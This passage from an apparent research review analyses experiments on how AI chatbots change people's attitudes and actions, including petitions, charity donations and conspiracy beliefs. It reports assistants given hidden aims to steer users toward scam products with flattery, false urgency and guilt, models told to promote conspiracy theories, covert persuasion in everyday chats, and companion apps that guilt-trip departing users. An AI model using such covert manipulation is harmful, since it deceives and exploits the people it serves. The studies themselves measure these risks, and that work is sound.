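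Akbulut and colleagues' measure of willingness to sign mixes the two processes. After the conversation or the information cards, participants could say whether they wanted to sign a petition that matched their final view. A yes counted only if that petition was on the side the chatbot or cards had argued for. Suppose 40% of people will sign any petition they agree with. If a chatbot increases the number of people on its side from 50 to 60 in every 100, the count rises from 20 to 24, even though nobody has become more willing to act on their views. The chatbots beat the cards on this measure in the policy experiments, but donations to an invented civic group did not differ significantly.

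### Chatbots against human persuaders

A good canvasser might also achieve an effect as large as 20 percentage points. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three experiments measured attitudes to British policy questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the fourth measured donations. The table gives each human group's effect on attitudes compared with a neutral chat.

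| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | £12 an hour, with £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | £24 an hour and about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, choice of issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
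| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

Every group except the ordinary recruits also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, the chatbots moved attitudes by about 13.9 points, more than any group did. None of the 275 people who argued in those experiments had an estimated effect as large as the chatbots' average.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the chatbot that had beaten them, read its instruction and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

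What did close the gap was slowing the chatbots down. They normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some chatbots wait about 92 seconds and aim for replies of about 51 words. The models followed requests for a particular length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

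*new target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × chatbot's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)*

For example, if a chatbot had averaged 57 words over the first 40% of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 57) ÷ 0.6 = 47 words. With these limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the chatbots and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

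The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and chatbot conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far attitudes moved. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so making more claims seems to have helped even when some were false. However, the researchers limited speed and length together, which also changed how the conversation felt, so it isn't clear whether the number of claims alone closed the gap.

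In an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg calls slowing models down "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". The evidence for this covers only attitudes, because the researchers didn't slow the chatbot that asked for donations. The petition experiments suggest that information drives attitudes but not signatures. If so, a rule that limits how much information a chatbot can deliver might do little to reduce its power to get people to act.

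### Raising money for Save the Children

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023 and raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors. The chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity. The control group could do the same after a neutral chat, so the final request was again the same across groups.

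Compared with the control group, the chatbot raised the average donation by 21.3p per person (confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p), which is why the chatbot is described as about three times as effective. The 14.7p difference is more reliable than the ratio, because a ratio changes a lot when the smaller number is uncertain. The ratio also leaves out what people would have given anyway. If the control group had given 30p on average, the totals would be about 51p with the chatbot and 37p with the canvassers, so the chatbot's total would be only 1.4 times as large.

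Most of the chatbot's advantage seems to come from larger donations rather than from more people giving. The share of people who donated anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the canvassers, while donors gave 12.9p more on average. The comparison of amounts isn't fully randomised, because the chatbot may have attracted different donors. Still, it suggests a gap in Fogg's model, which covers whether a behaviour occurs but not how much of it people do. One could treat giving at least 10p, at least 20p and so on as separate target behaviours, each harder than the last, but Fogg doesn't say how their thresholds would relate.

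Participants also rated their conversation partner on the seven strategies from the petition experiment, and the chatbot scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The largest difference, 15 points on a 100-point scale, was for helping people plan how to act, although the chatbot was instructed to give information about impact. This is weak evidence that the chatbot was a good facilitator, because people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and nobody varied the amount of planning in the conversations. Separating the effect of help from that of motivation would take a factorial design like the one for the energy study.

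The contest also favoured the chatbot because canvassers, who usually make their case aloud, had to type. They couldn't start writing until their partner had replied, and they couldn't paste in prepared text. These rules kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a canvasser on a doorstep can use their voice and face and doesn't take a minute and a half to answer. The result shows that the chatbot was better at fundraising by text message, but not that it was better at fundraising in general.

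Without a conversation, the advantage over human writers may be much smaller. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short social media posts for cancer charities and let them divide a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. Posts by a language model raised slightly more than posts by people with training in behavioural science or by ordinary writers with a financial incentive. The posts competed for the same 10 cents and were limited to 280 characters, so the language model couldn't benefit from a chatbot's ability to deliver a lot of information quickly. Because their designs differ in these ways, the two studies can't show exactly how much the conversation itself adds.

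### A second request months later

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants another £1 and asked them again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Their estimated effects differed by 1.4p, with a confidence interval from −2.2p to 5.0p.

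The request and the cost of saying yes were essentially the same as before, so Fogg's model suggests that the extra motivation had gone. This fits his description of motivation as a wave. But people who had given generously in the spring may have felt they had done their share, which would hide any remaining motivation. The effects on attitudes in the first three experiments lasted a little better. After five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

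### Easy acts and paid attention

Both teams warn that the acts they measured were easy. Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants donated from a bonus they had just received, so they didn't need to find a bank card. AppcoUK's donors had given the charity an average of about £36 each. The petition researchers say that vaccination, dieting and choice of news would be better tests of whether chatbots can change more consequential behaviour.

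Easy acts also make Fogg's model harder to test. If almost everyone can do what the chatbot asks, the experiment has little chance of showing that greater ability makes people more likely to act. A chatbot could help more if the petition required a letter to an MP or the donation required a monthly direct debit, because it could draft the letter or fill in the form.

Participants earned about £12 an hour. The donation conversations lasted a median of 10 minutes and the attitude conversations 14, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to hold people's attention that long outside a paid survey. People who lose no pay by closing the window may never reach the request, so the effect per conversation in these experiments isn't an estimate of the effect per person a campaign contacts. If only one person in ten stayed for the whole conversation, and those who left were unaffected,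 an effect of 20 signatures per 100 conversations would become 2 per 100 people contacted. Studies of everyday use need to measure both how many people stay and how the conversation affects them.

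## Laboratory experiments on choices, trust and planning

The petition and donation experiments measured real acts, but their chatbots could affect motivation, ability and triggers at once. Other laboratory experiments varied something narrower, such as an assistant's hidden aim or how a chatbot helps people plan. Most of these recorded ratings, written plans or stated intentions instead of acts, so they are weaker evidence of steering than they appear from their headline figures.

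### Assistants with hidden aims

A shopping assistant that secretly favours one product works mainly on motivation, by making that product more attractive. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each discussed three decisions with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4o. Half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and a website for buying clothes, while the other half chose how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

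Each decision came with a description of a fictional user's needs and four options, only one of them good. The three bad products were a probable scam with few or no reviews, an over-budget product with unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees. The bad ways of coping were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three assistants. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden aim. It scored 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The researchers treated the highest-rated option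 as the person's choice.

| Change in the highest-rated option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, but its main text and detailed tables agree on the ones given here. The first and third rows include people who switched from one bad option to another. A simpler measure is to count everyone who ended up preferring the good option, whether they had preferred it all along or moved to it. By that count, participants ranked the good product first in about 48% of decisions after a neutral conversation and 15% after one with a hidden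 aim.

The statistical tests treat each person's three decisions as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But even if each person counted only once, a gap of 33 percentage points would be about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

More than a quarter of the neutral group's purchase decisions also moved to a bad option, which Sabour and colleagues think may reflect biases in the model. They conclude that people are easier to manipulate when making purchases, because 49.4% of those decisions moved to a bad option, compared with 32.2% of the emotional ones. These averages include the neutral group, where the gap was already 15.5 points. With the hidden aim, the share was 33.1 points higher than in the neutral group for purchases and 29.5 points higher for emotional problems, so the aim had almost the same effect in both.

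The ratings changed only modestly. With the hidden aim, the promoted product's average rating rose from 5.5 to 7.0, while the good product's fell from 6.4 to 5.8. This was enough to reverse their order because they had started less than a point apart. If the good product had started with a much bigger lead, the same conversation might have changed few choices.

The list of tactics made no clear difference, but with only 38 people in each of the two purchase groups, the experiment could have missed an effect of ten percentage points in either direction. The assistant without the list may also have used many of the same tactics on its own. The list may have made the manipulation more obvious. When asked for their impressions of the purchase assistant, 28.9% of people who used the version with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the version with only the hidden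 aim and none for the neutral version.

Some of the tactics fit motivation well. About 30% of the third assistant's replies about purchases, and 46% of those about emotional problems, tried to create pleasant associations with the promoted option. Another 23% of its replies about purchases diverted attention from drawbacks, which is harder to classify. If a user overlooks a monthly fee, the product seems more affordable, and Fogg counts money under ability. Or perhaps neither motivation nor ability changed. Someone who wanted a reliable tracker within budget may still have wanted one afterwards, but been wrong about which product met those criteria.

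Fogg's model is designed to explain whether someone performs a behaviour, not which of four similar products they choose. A researcher could treat buying each of the four trackers as a separate target behaviour, but all four might be above the activation threshold, and the model doesn't rank them.

Sabour and colleagues contrast AI assistants with advertisements, whose commercial purpose people recognise and distrust. Their experiment can't show how much knowing the purpose matters, since no group knew the assistant's aim. Randomly telling some participants the aim, as in the sales version of the energy check, would show how much it matters.

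### A score that mixes compliance, trust and emotion

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), the team behind the DarkPatterns-LLM classification of harms, studied how people respond to manipulative text. They gave 120 people twelve tasks each, with AI responses that claimed expert authority, created emotional urgency, said that most people agreed or appealed to the common good. Neutral responses with comparable content served as the control.

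These framings also mostly target motivation, although urgency is close to a trigger because it tells people to act now.

The main outcome is the Behavioral Vulnerability Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.58 for authority, 0.53 for emotional urgency, 0.49 for social proof, 0.46 for the common good and 0.22 for the control. It also rose with the strength of the manipulation, from 0.41 for mild appeals to authority to 0.74 for strong ones. The formula is:

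*index = a × compliance + b × (1 − trust calibration) + c × emotional reactivity*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are weights, which the paper doesn't report. A score of 0.58 doesn't mean that 58% of people did what the AI suggested, and subtracting 0.22 from it doesn't show that authority steered 36% of them. The invented figures below, which use equal weights, show two very different ways of getting the same scores.

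| Invented case | Compliance | 1 − trust calibration | Emotional reactivity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Authority changes only trust and emotion | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Authority mainly changes compliance | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

In the second row, nobody acts differently, whereas in the third, authority raises compliance by 68 percentage points.

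Asif and colleagues describe the index's trust component, trust calibration, as the change in a person's self-reported trust in AI during the study. If that change goes into the formula unaltered, someone who spots the manipulation and loses trust in the AI gets a higher vulnerability score. Someone who angrily rejects the advice might also score higher, because the index counts emotional reactions.

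A composite score can be useful for comparing conditions when its parts measure the same thing, but following advice, trusting a machine and feeling upset are different and can move in opposite directions. The researchers recorded whether each participant accepted or rejected each suggestion, so they could have measured steering simply by reporting the compliance rate for each framing. The paper reports only the index, which supports the conclusion that manipulative wording affected people but can't be used to estimate how many people it steered.

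The same study also used an index of how long the effects last. A week later, it was 0.61 for authority and 0.32 for the control, which involved no manipulation. About half of the authority score may therefore have nothing to do with manipulation.

### Help with goals and plans

Chatbots usually mix practical help with persuasion. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher who compared GPT-4 with human persuaders says that concrete logistical support, such as recommending vegan brands, was one of the main reasons GPT-4 did better. But GPT-4 also wrote four times as many sentences, made more arguments and agreed with people more often, so the practical help may not explain its better results.

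Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested different kinds of chatbot help separately. They randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots, each of which asked them to choose a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning a programming language, and plan a first action.

The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then asked for both. The second added guidance, taking people through the task one step at a time with fixed messages and general examples. The third replaced those examples with suggestions tailored to the person's goal. The fourth added feedback to the guidance, asking for anything that was missing and not continuing until the person answered. The fifth combined guidance, tailored suggestions and feedback.

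Coders scored each goal from 0 to 4 for specificity. They also scored each plan from 0 to 4 for whether it named an action, gave a cue for starting it, linked the cue to the action and specified a time or place. Participants rated how strongly they intended to carry out the action.

| Chatbot | Specificity of goal | Quality of plan | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed questions | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
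| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Guidance and feedback both improved goals and plans. Adding tailored suggestions to guidance alone improved neither. The last four rows form a 2 × 2 design like the one for the energy study, so they also show whether suggestions work better with feedback. Suggestions may work better with feedback for specificity, since they lowered that score by 0.11 without feedback and raised it by 0.21 with it. But the researchers advise caution about the 0.21 increase because its statistical support is weak.

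The study's design partly explains the large effect of feedback. The chatbot didn't let people continue until they had supplied the details it required, and the coders then gave points for much the same details. The result shows that the chatbot could get people to write complete plans, but not that they became better at planning or that a complete plan was more useful to them.

Classifying this help as ability is also questionable. The chatbot made it easier to write a marathon plan, but it didn't shorten the training or free up an evening for it. A cue such as "when I get home from work" may matter more as a future trigger than as an increase in ability. In that case, the chatbot would have changed two of Fogg's factors, for a behaviour that people would perform days later, if at all.

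People who used the full chatbot had weaker intentions to act than those who answered two fixed questions, by 0.65 points, or about half a standard deviation. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that detailed planning made people more aware of the effort involved, or that people felt the goal was no longer fully their own. The evidence for the first explanation is mixed, because users of the full chatbot didn't rate their goals as more difficult or less attainable.

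The wording of the question may explain some of the difference. Participants said whether they intended to perform the action they had written down. It is easier to agree strongly with "I intend to exercise more" than with "I intend to run in the park at seven on Tuesday". Someone with the specific plan may be more likely to go running despite giving a lower rating.

Nobody checked whether participants carried out their plans, so the trial can't show which effect would be larger. In an invented example, 80 people in 100 intend to act on a vague plan and 30 of them do. If detailed planning reduces the number who intend to act to 70 but 35 of them follow through, the chatbot has helped. If only 25 follow through, it has done harm, even though it improved every plan. Training sessions recorded on participants' phones over the following month would have been a better outcome measure than the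 coders' scores or the intention ratings.

### Conspiracy beliefs and the posts people would share

Measuring beliefs and actions separately can show whether they change together. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first of four studies, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

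The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. When it was instructed to use accurate and truthful arguments, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. The increase was smaller partly because the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. In all four studies, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first study, this left their belief 5.8 points lower than at the start.

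The fourth study, with 1,272 people, came closer to measuring behaviour. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the conspiracy theory and rated how likely they would be to share it publicly. The table shows the results when the researchers told four models to promote the theory. The last column is the change in the percentage of people who both wrote a post supporting the theory and put the chance of sharing it above 50 out of 100.

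| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Change in people who would share a supporting post (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. The other three models raised belief substantially, but none produced a statistically significant increase in the share of people who would post in support. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the share who would post against the theory by 5.5 percentage points, a small but statistically significant effect. When the models argued against the theories, the share who would post in support fell by an average of 23.9 points, and the share who would post against rose by 22.2 points.

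Costello and colleagues report that arguing against conspiracy theories shifted posts 28 times as much as promoting them did. That figure includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 did the opposite of what it was told. When the models followed their instructions, the ratio was about three. The effect on posts supporting conspiracy theories averaged about 7 points across the three compliant models, so promotion may well have modestly increased such posts, though the groups were too small to establish this for each model.

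The difference also depends on how posts would have changed without persuasion. The experiment didn't include a neutral conversation, because earlier studies had found that beliefs hardly change after one. But posts might still change, because people asked to write a second post in a university study might become more careful whatever the chatbot says. If caution alone would have reduced supporting posts by about 8 points, the effect of promotion would be to add about 15 points and the effect of arguing against would be to remove about 16, so the difference would almost disappear. A control group could test this.

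If the asymmetry is real, it supports Fogg's view that changing what people think is an unreliable way to change what they do. Changes in belief and in sharing were only moderately related, with correlations of 0.41 when the chatbot promoted the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it. The asymmetry also appeared among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the chatbot's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public about claims that might be false, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation.

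That concern can be classified in two ways in Fogg's model. Fear of what friends will think is social rejection, which is a motivator, but posting something that friends find odd is social deviance, which lowers ability. The experiment doesn't show which classification is better.

### Why people argue less with an AI

People can also resist persuasion by arguing back. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. He told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, which were meant to talk participants out of their initial view.

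Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with a machine whose position seems fixed. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so people who don't argue back are easier to persuade.

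Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared with a one-way message. The model wrote the replies under both labels, so better arguments can't explain the original difference.

The effect of the AI label may not extend to every subject. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on experiments in which a chatbot changed beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The label may have mattered for exercise because people have plenty to say about their own preferences, while few can answer detailed evidence about a moon landing. An experiment would have to vary the topic to test this.

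None of Fogg's three factors covers resistance. It works better to treat arguing back as a separate behaviour than as lower motivation to do what the chatbot recommends, which is a result of resistance. The other side's claim is the trigger, the hope of changing their mind supplies motivation, and knowing the subject supplies ability. Telling people that their partner is an AI reduces that hope. The same chatbot message can then move someone towards one behaviour and away from another, and a test of persuasion that codes only the chatbot's side of the transcript will miss the user's counterarguments.

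### What hypothetical choices leave out

Participants in the donation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues gave real money. But in Sabour and colleagues' study, the subscription tracker didn't exist, nobody paid for it, and the needs and budget belonged to a fictional user. A participant who gave the tracker 8 out of 10 might have abandoned a real purchase at the payment page. The study left out the cost that makes buying difficult and the moment when someone has to act, so it didn't test what Fogg calls ability and triggers.

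This could make the effects too large or too small. Participants may accept bad advice more readily when a mistake has no consequences, and they can't read independent reviews or ask a friend. But someone who badly wants to lose weight may be more receptive to a false promise than a participant who only imagines wanting to. Participants also had to talk for at least ten turns, while a real customer might have left after two, and the researchers paid a bonus for good conversations and prompt completion.

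Researchers can't ethically talk people into buying an unsuitable weight-loss drug, but in a hypothetical task they can compare how assistants with different instructions change people's ratings of one. Random assignment makes that comparison sound, even if the effect on real purchases would be a different size. Costello and colleagues also cite evidence that people's stated willingness to share a post is informative about what they actually share.

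A safer test of real purchases would give each participant £30 to spend on ordinary products and let them keep what they bought and any change. Researchers could randomise the assistant's aim, record what people bought and offer everyone a refund the next day. The refund requests would also show how many purchases people still wanted after a night's thought. Felix Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence outside the laboratory.

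## Chatbot influence in everyday use over weeks

People usually open a chatbot for help with tasks such as writing an email or finding a recipe, not because they are being paid to argue about politics with it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can change people's opinions in everyday use if it has to wait for them to bring up the subject. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot that argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

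Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The contrast looks about twice as large in percentage points as in standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve and people answer yes above some cut-off, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves at most about 14 people in 100 across it. A shift of 21 suggests that many participants were close to the cut-off, or that answers to this question changed more than attitudes overall. Standard deviations are therefore the safer basis for comparing the two kinds of persuasion.

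The covert effect is also small relative to the likely error. With three groups of about 1,050 people each, a simple comparison between two of them would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.085. The true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to 0.12, which is a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for earlier attitudes would narrow that range.

The open conversation may have had an advantage because it came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. In earlier British experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40% of its immediate size, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect.

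### Few exposures or weak ones

A covert chatbot that waits for a topic has no effect on people who never mention it. The average effect over a whole group is therefore:

*average effect = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed*

An average effect of 0.034 could mean that the topic came up for everyone and hardly affected them. If it came up for a quarter of the group, the effect on those people was about 0.14. If it came up for only 9%, the covert arguments worked as well on them as the open conversation did on the third group.

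Data on ordinary chatbot use suggest that exposure was probably low. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which 28.8% were practical guidance, 24.4% were seeking information and 23.9% were writing. Some questions about economic policy would count as seeking information, but any one policy can account for only a very small share of that category.

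If the arguments were strong but rare, an operator could gain more influence by having the chatbot cover fifty topics instead of one, or raise the subject itself. If the arguments were weak, adding more might have little effect. They could well have been weaker than open persuasion, because a chatbot that has to answer the user's question and hide its aim has less room to make a case.

Conversation logs can help separate these explanations, but comparing people who raised the topic with people who didn't would be misleading. Someone who asks a chatbot about economic policy probably has firmer views on it than someone who asks only about recipes. A fairer analysis would compare the final attitudes of people who raised the topic in the covert group with those of people who raised it in the unmodified group. As long as the two chatbots behaved identically until the first mention, the covert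 arguments can't have affected who raised it. Counting later mentions could bias the comparison, since an irritating argument could put someone off the subject.

Kalla's experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether weeks of covert persuasion would change what people do. In the petition experiments, effects on attitudes poorly predicted effects on signing. A chatbot that barely changed opinions might still get a few existing supporters to act, but only if it asked them to.

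### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that they probably do, at least for democracies, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) likewise says that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure".

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a report that when an American campaign's chatbot texted voters, only 1.7% answered. Of those who did, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand people contacted. Even if a conversation raised the rate of some behaviour by 20 percentage points among everyone who answered, the campaign would gain only 0.34 extra acts per 100 people contacted.

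Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterm elections, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But seeing an ad is different from talking with a chatbot, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Tadepalli also points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of reach. This is better evidence that the operations reached few people than that their messages were unpersuasive.

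"Enforced" is also a little too strong for some of the surveys. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. People who start such a conversation seem fairly willing to continue it. Getting them to start is harder, though, and these participants had already agreed to take part in exchange for a fee.

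Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. Simon reports that they estimate a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. In their immigration experiment with 5,198 participants, the effects of a chatbot and a video of a human advocate were statistically indistinguishable, both immediately and five weeks later. These figures suggest that chatbots can be useful to campaigns even though campaigns must first get people's attention, but the cost estimate doesn't show how many voters a campaign could reach at that price.

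People who take the risk more seriously can cite the petition and donation experiments, in which conversations of about ten minutes changed what people did. Those results cover people who engaged with the chatbot, while Kalla's 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, whether or not they raised the topic. The findings can both be right, because a survey experiment doesn't show how many people would engage outside it.

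### Exposure and timing as part of the trigger

Fogg's model explains why people who would respond to a request in a survey may never respond to it at home. Researchers in the petition experiments controlled when the trigger arrived, but campaigners can't be sure that anyone will notice theirs.

Starting the conversation is also a behaviour, with its own motivation, ability and trigger. The survey pays people to start and shows them the chat window. A campaign's text message has to get a reply from someone who may be busy and has no particular wish to talk to a chatbot about a candidate. Most of the voters in Tadepalli's example did not start the conversation, so the chatbot's skill at argument hardly mattered.

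Kalla's covert chatbot had the user's attention, but the user had usually come for something else. Since it argued for an opinion, it also had no target behaviour to trigger. At best, its arguments would raise motivation for some later act, such as voting, and that motivation might have faded by then.

Advice about household spending is better timed, because people make spending decisions every day. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), about 4,000 Americans in a survey experiment received information about past inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant, both, or neither. People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

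Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that households may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it. If so, the advice worked mainly on ability, by reducing the mental effort of turning a forecast into a decision. It may also have increased motivation by giving people a reason to save. Either way, the advice steered people on a question they cared about, with no campaigner behind it. However, the study was a paid survey, so it doesn't show how many people would ask a chatbot about inflation unprompted.

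### Companion apps and the goodbye

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. The company that runs it usually earns money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so it benefits when people keep talking. Every conversation, whatever its topic, gives the chatbot a chance to ask them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots do when a user says goodbye.

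The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Using a list of 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl", they found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The figure was 11.8% in an earlier study in which people talked to a companion every day for a week. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in over half of the longest. Manual checks found the method accurate. However, the search covered whole conversations, so longer ones had more chances of a match, which may explain some of the increase.

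The audit covered six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion before saying goodbye. The researchers found one of six manipulative tactics in 37% of the replies to 1,200 farewells. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), some hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, and some used metaphors of physical restraint.

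The apps' replies were real, but what the paper calls "real farewells" came from simulated users. The apps might reply differently to a person who has talked to the same companion for months than to a simulated stranger after four exchanges. The audit also can't establish whether the companies designed the tactics or the language models learned them from fiction, where clingy characters are common. Fogg's captology would count only the designed tactics as persuasion, but both kinds can steer users.

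If people say goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations and 37% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, the tactics appear in about 4% to 9% of conversations. Someone who has one conversation a day would encounter them two to five times in eight weeks. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different apps, but even two encounters is more than many people would have with a chatbot that tried to influence them only when they mentioned one economic policy.

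De Freitas and colleagues reproduced the manipulative farewells in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. The farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The researchers measured behaviour rather than opinion, recording how long people stayed, how many messages they sent and how many words they wrote.

"Up to 14 times" describes the largest effect, and a ratio can be large because the starting number is tiny. If people send an average of 0.2 messages after an ordinary farewell, 14 times as many is 2.8 messages, which may take a minute or two. Those minutes add up for a company with millions of users, but we can learn little from them about whether any one person spends the evening differently.

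Fogg's model fits the goodbye well in most respects. The app is open, the user is paying attention to it, and replying takes a few words, so ability is about as high as it can be. A question or a hint is enough of a trigger, and the user needs little motivation. But the kind of motivation fits the model badly. In the study, curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while enjoyment didn't. Curiosity is close to hope, but anger isn't among Fogg's six motivators. The study counts a user who types "I said I have to go" as engaged, even though the message is a protest.

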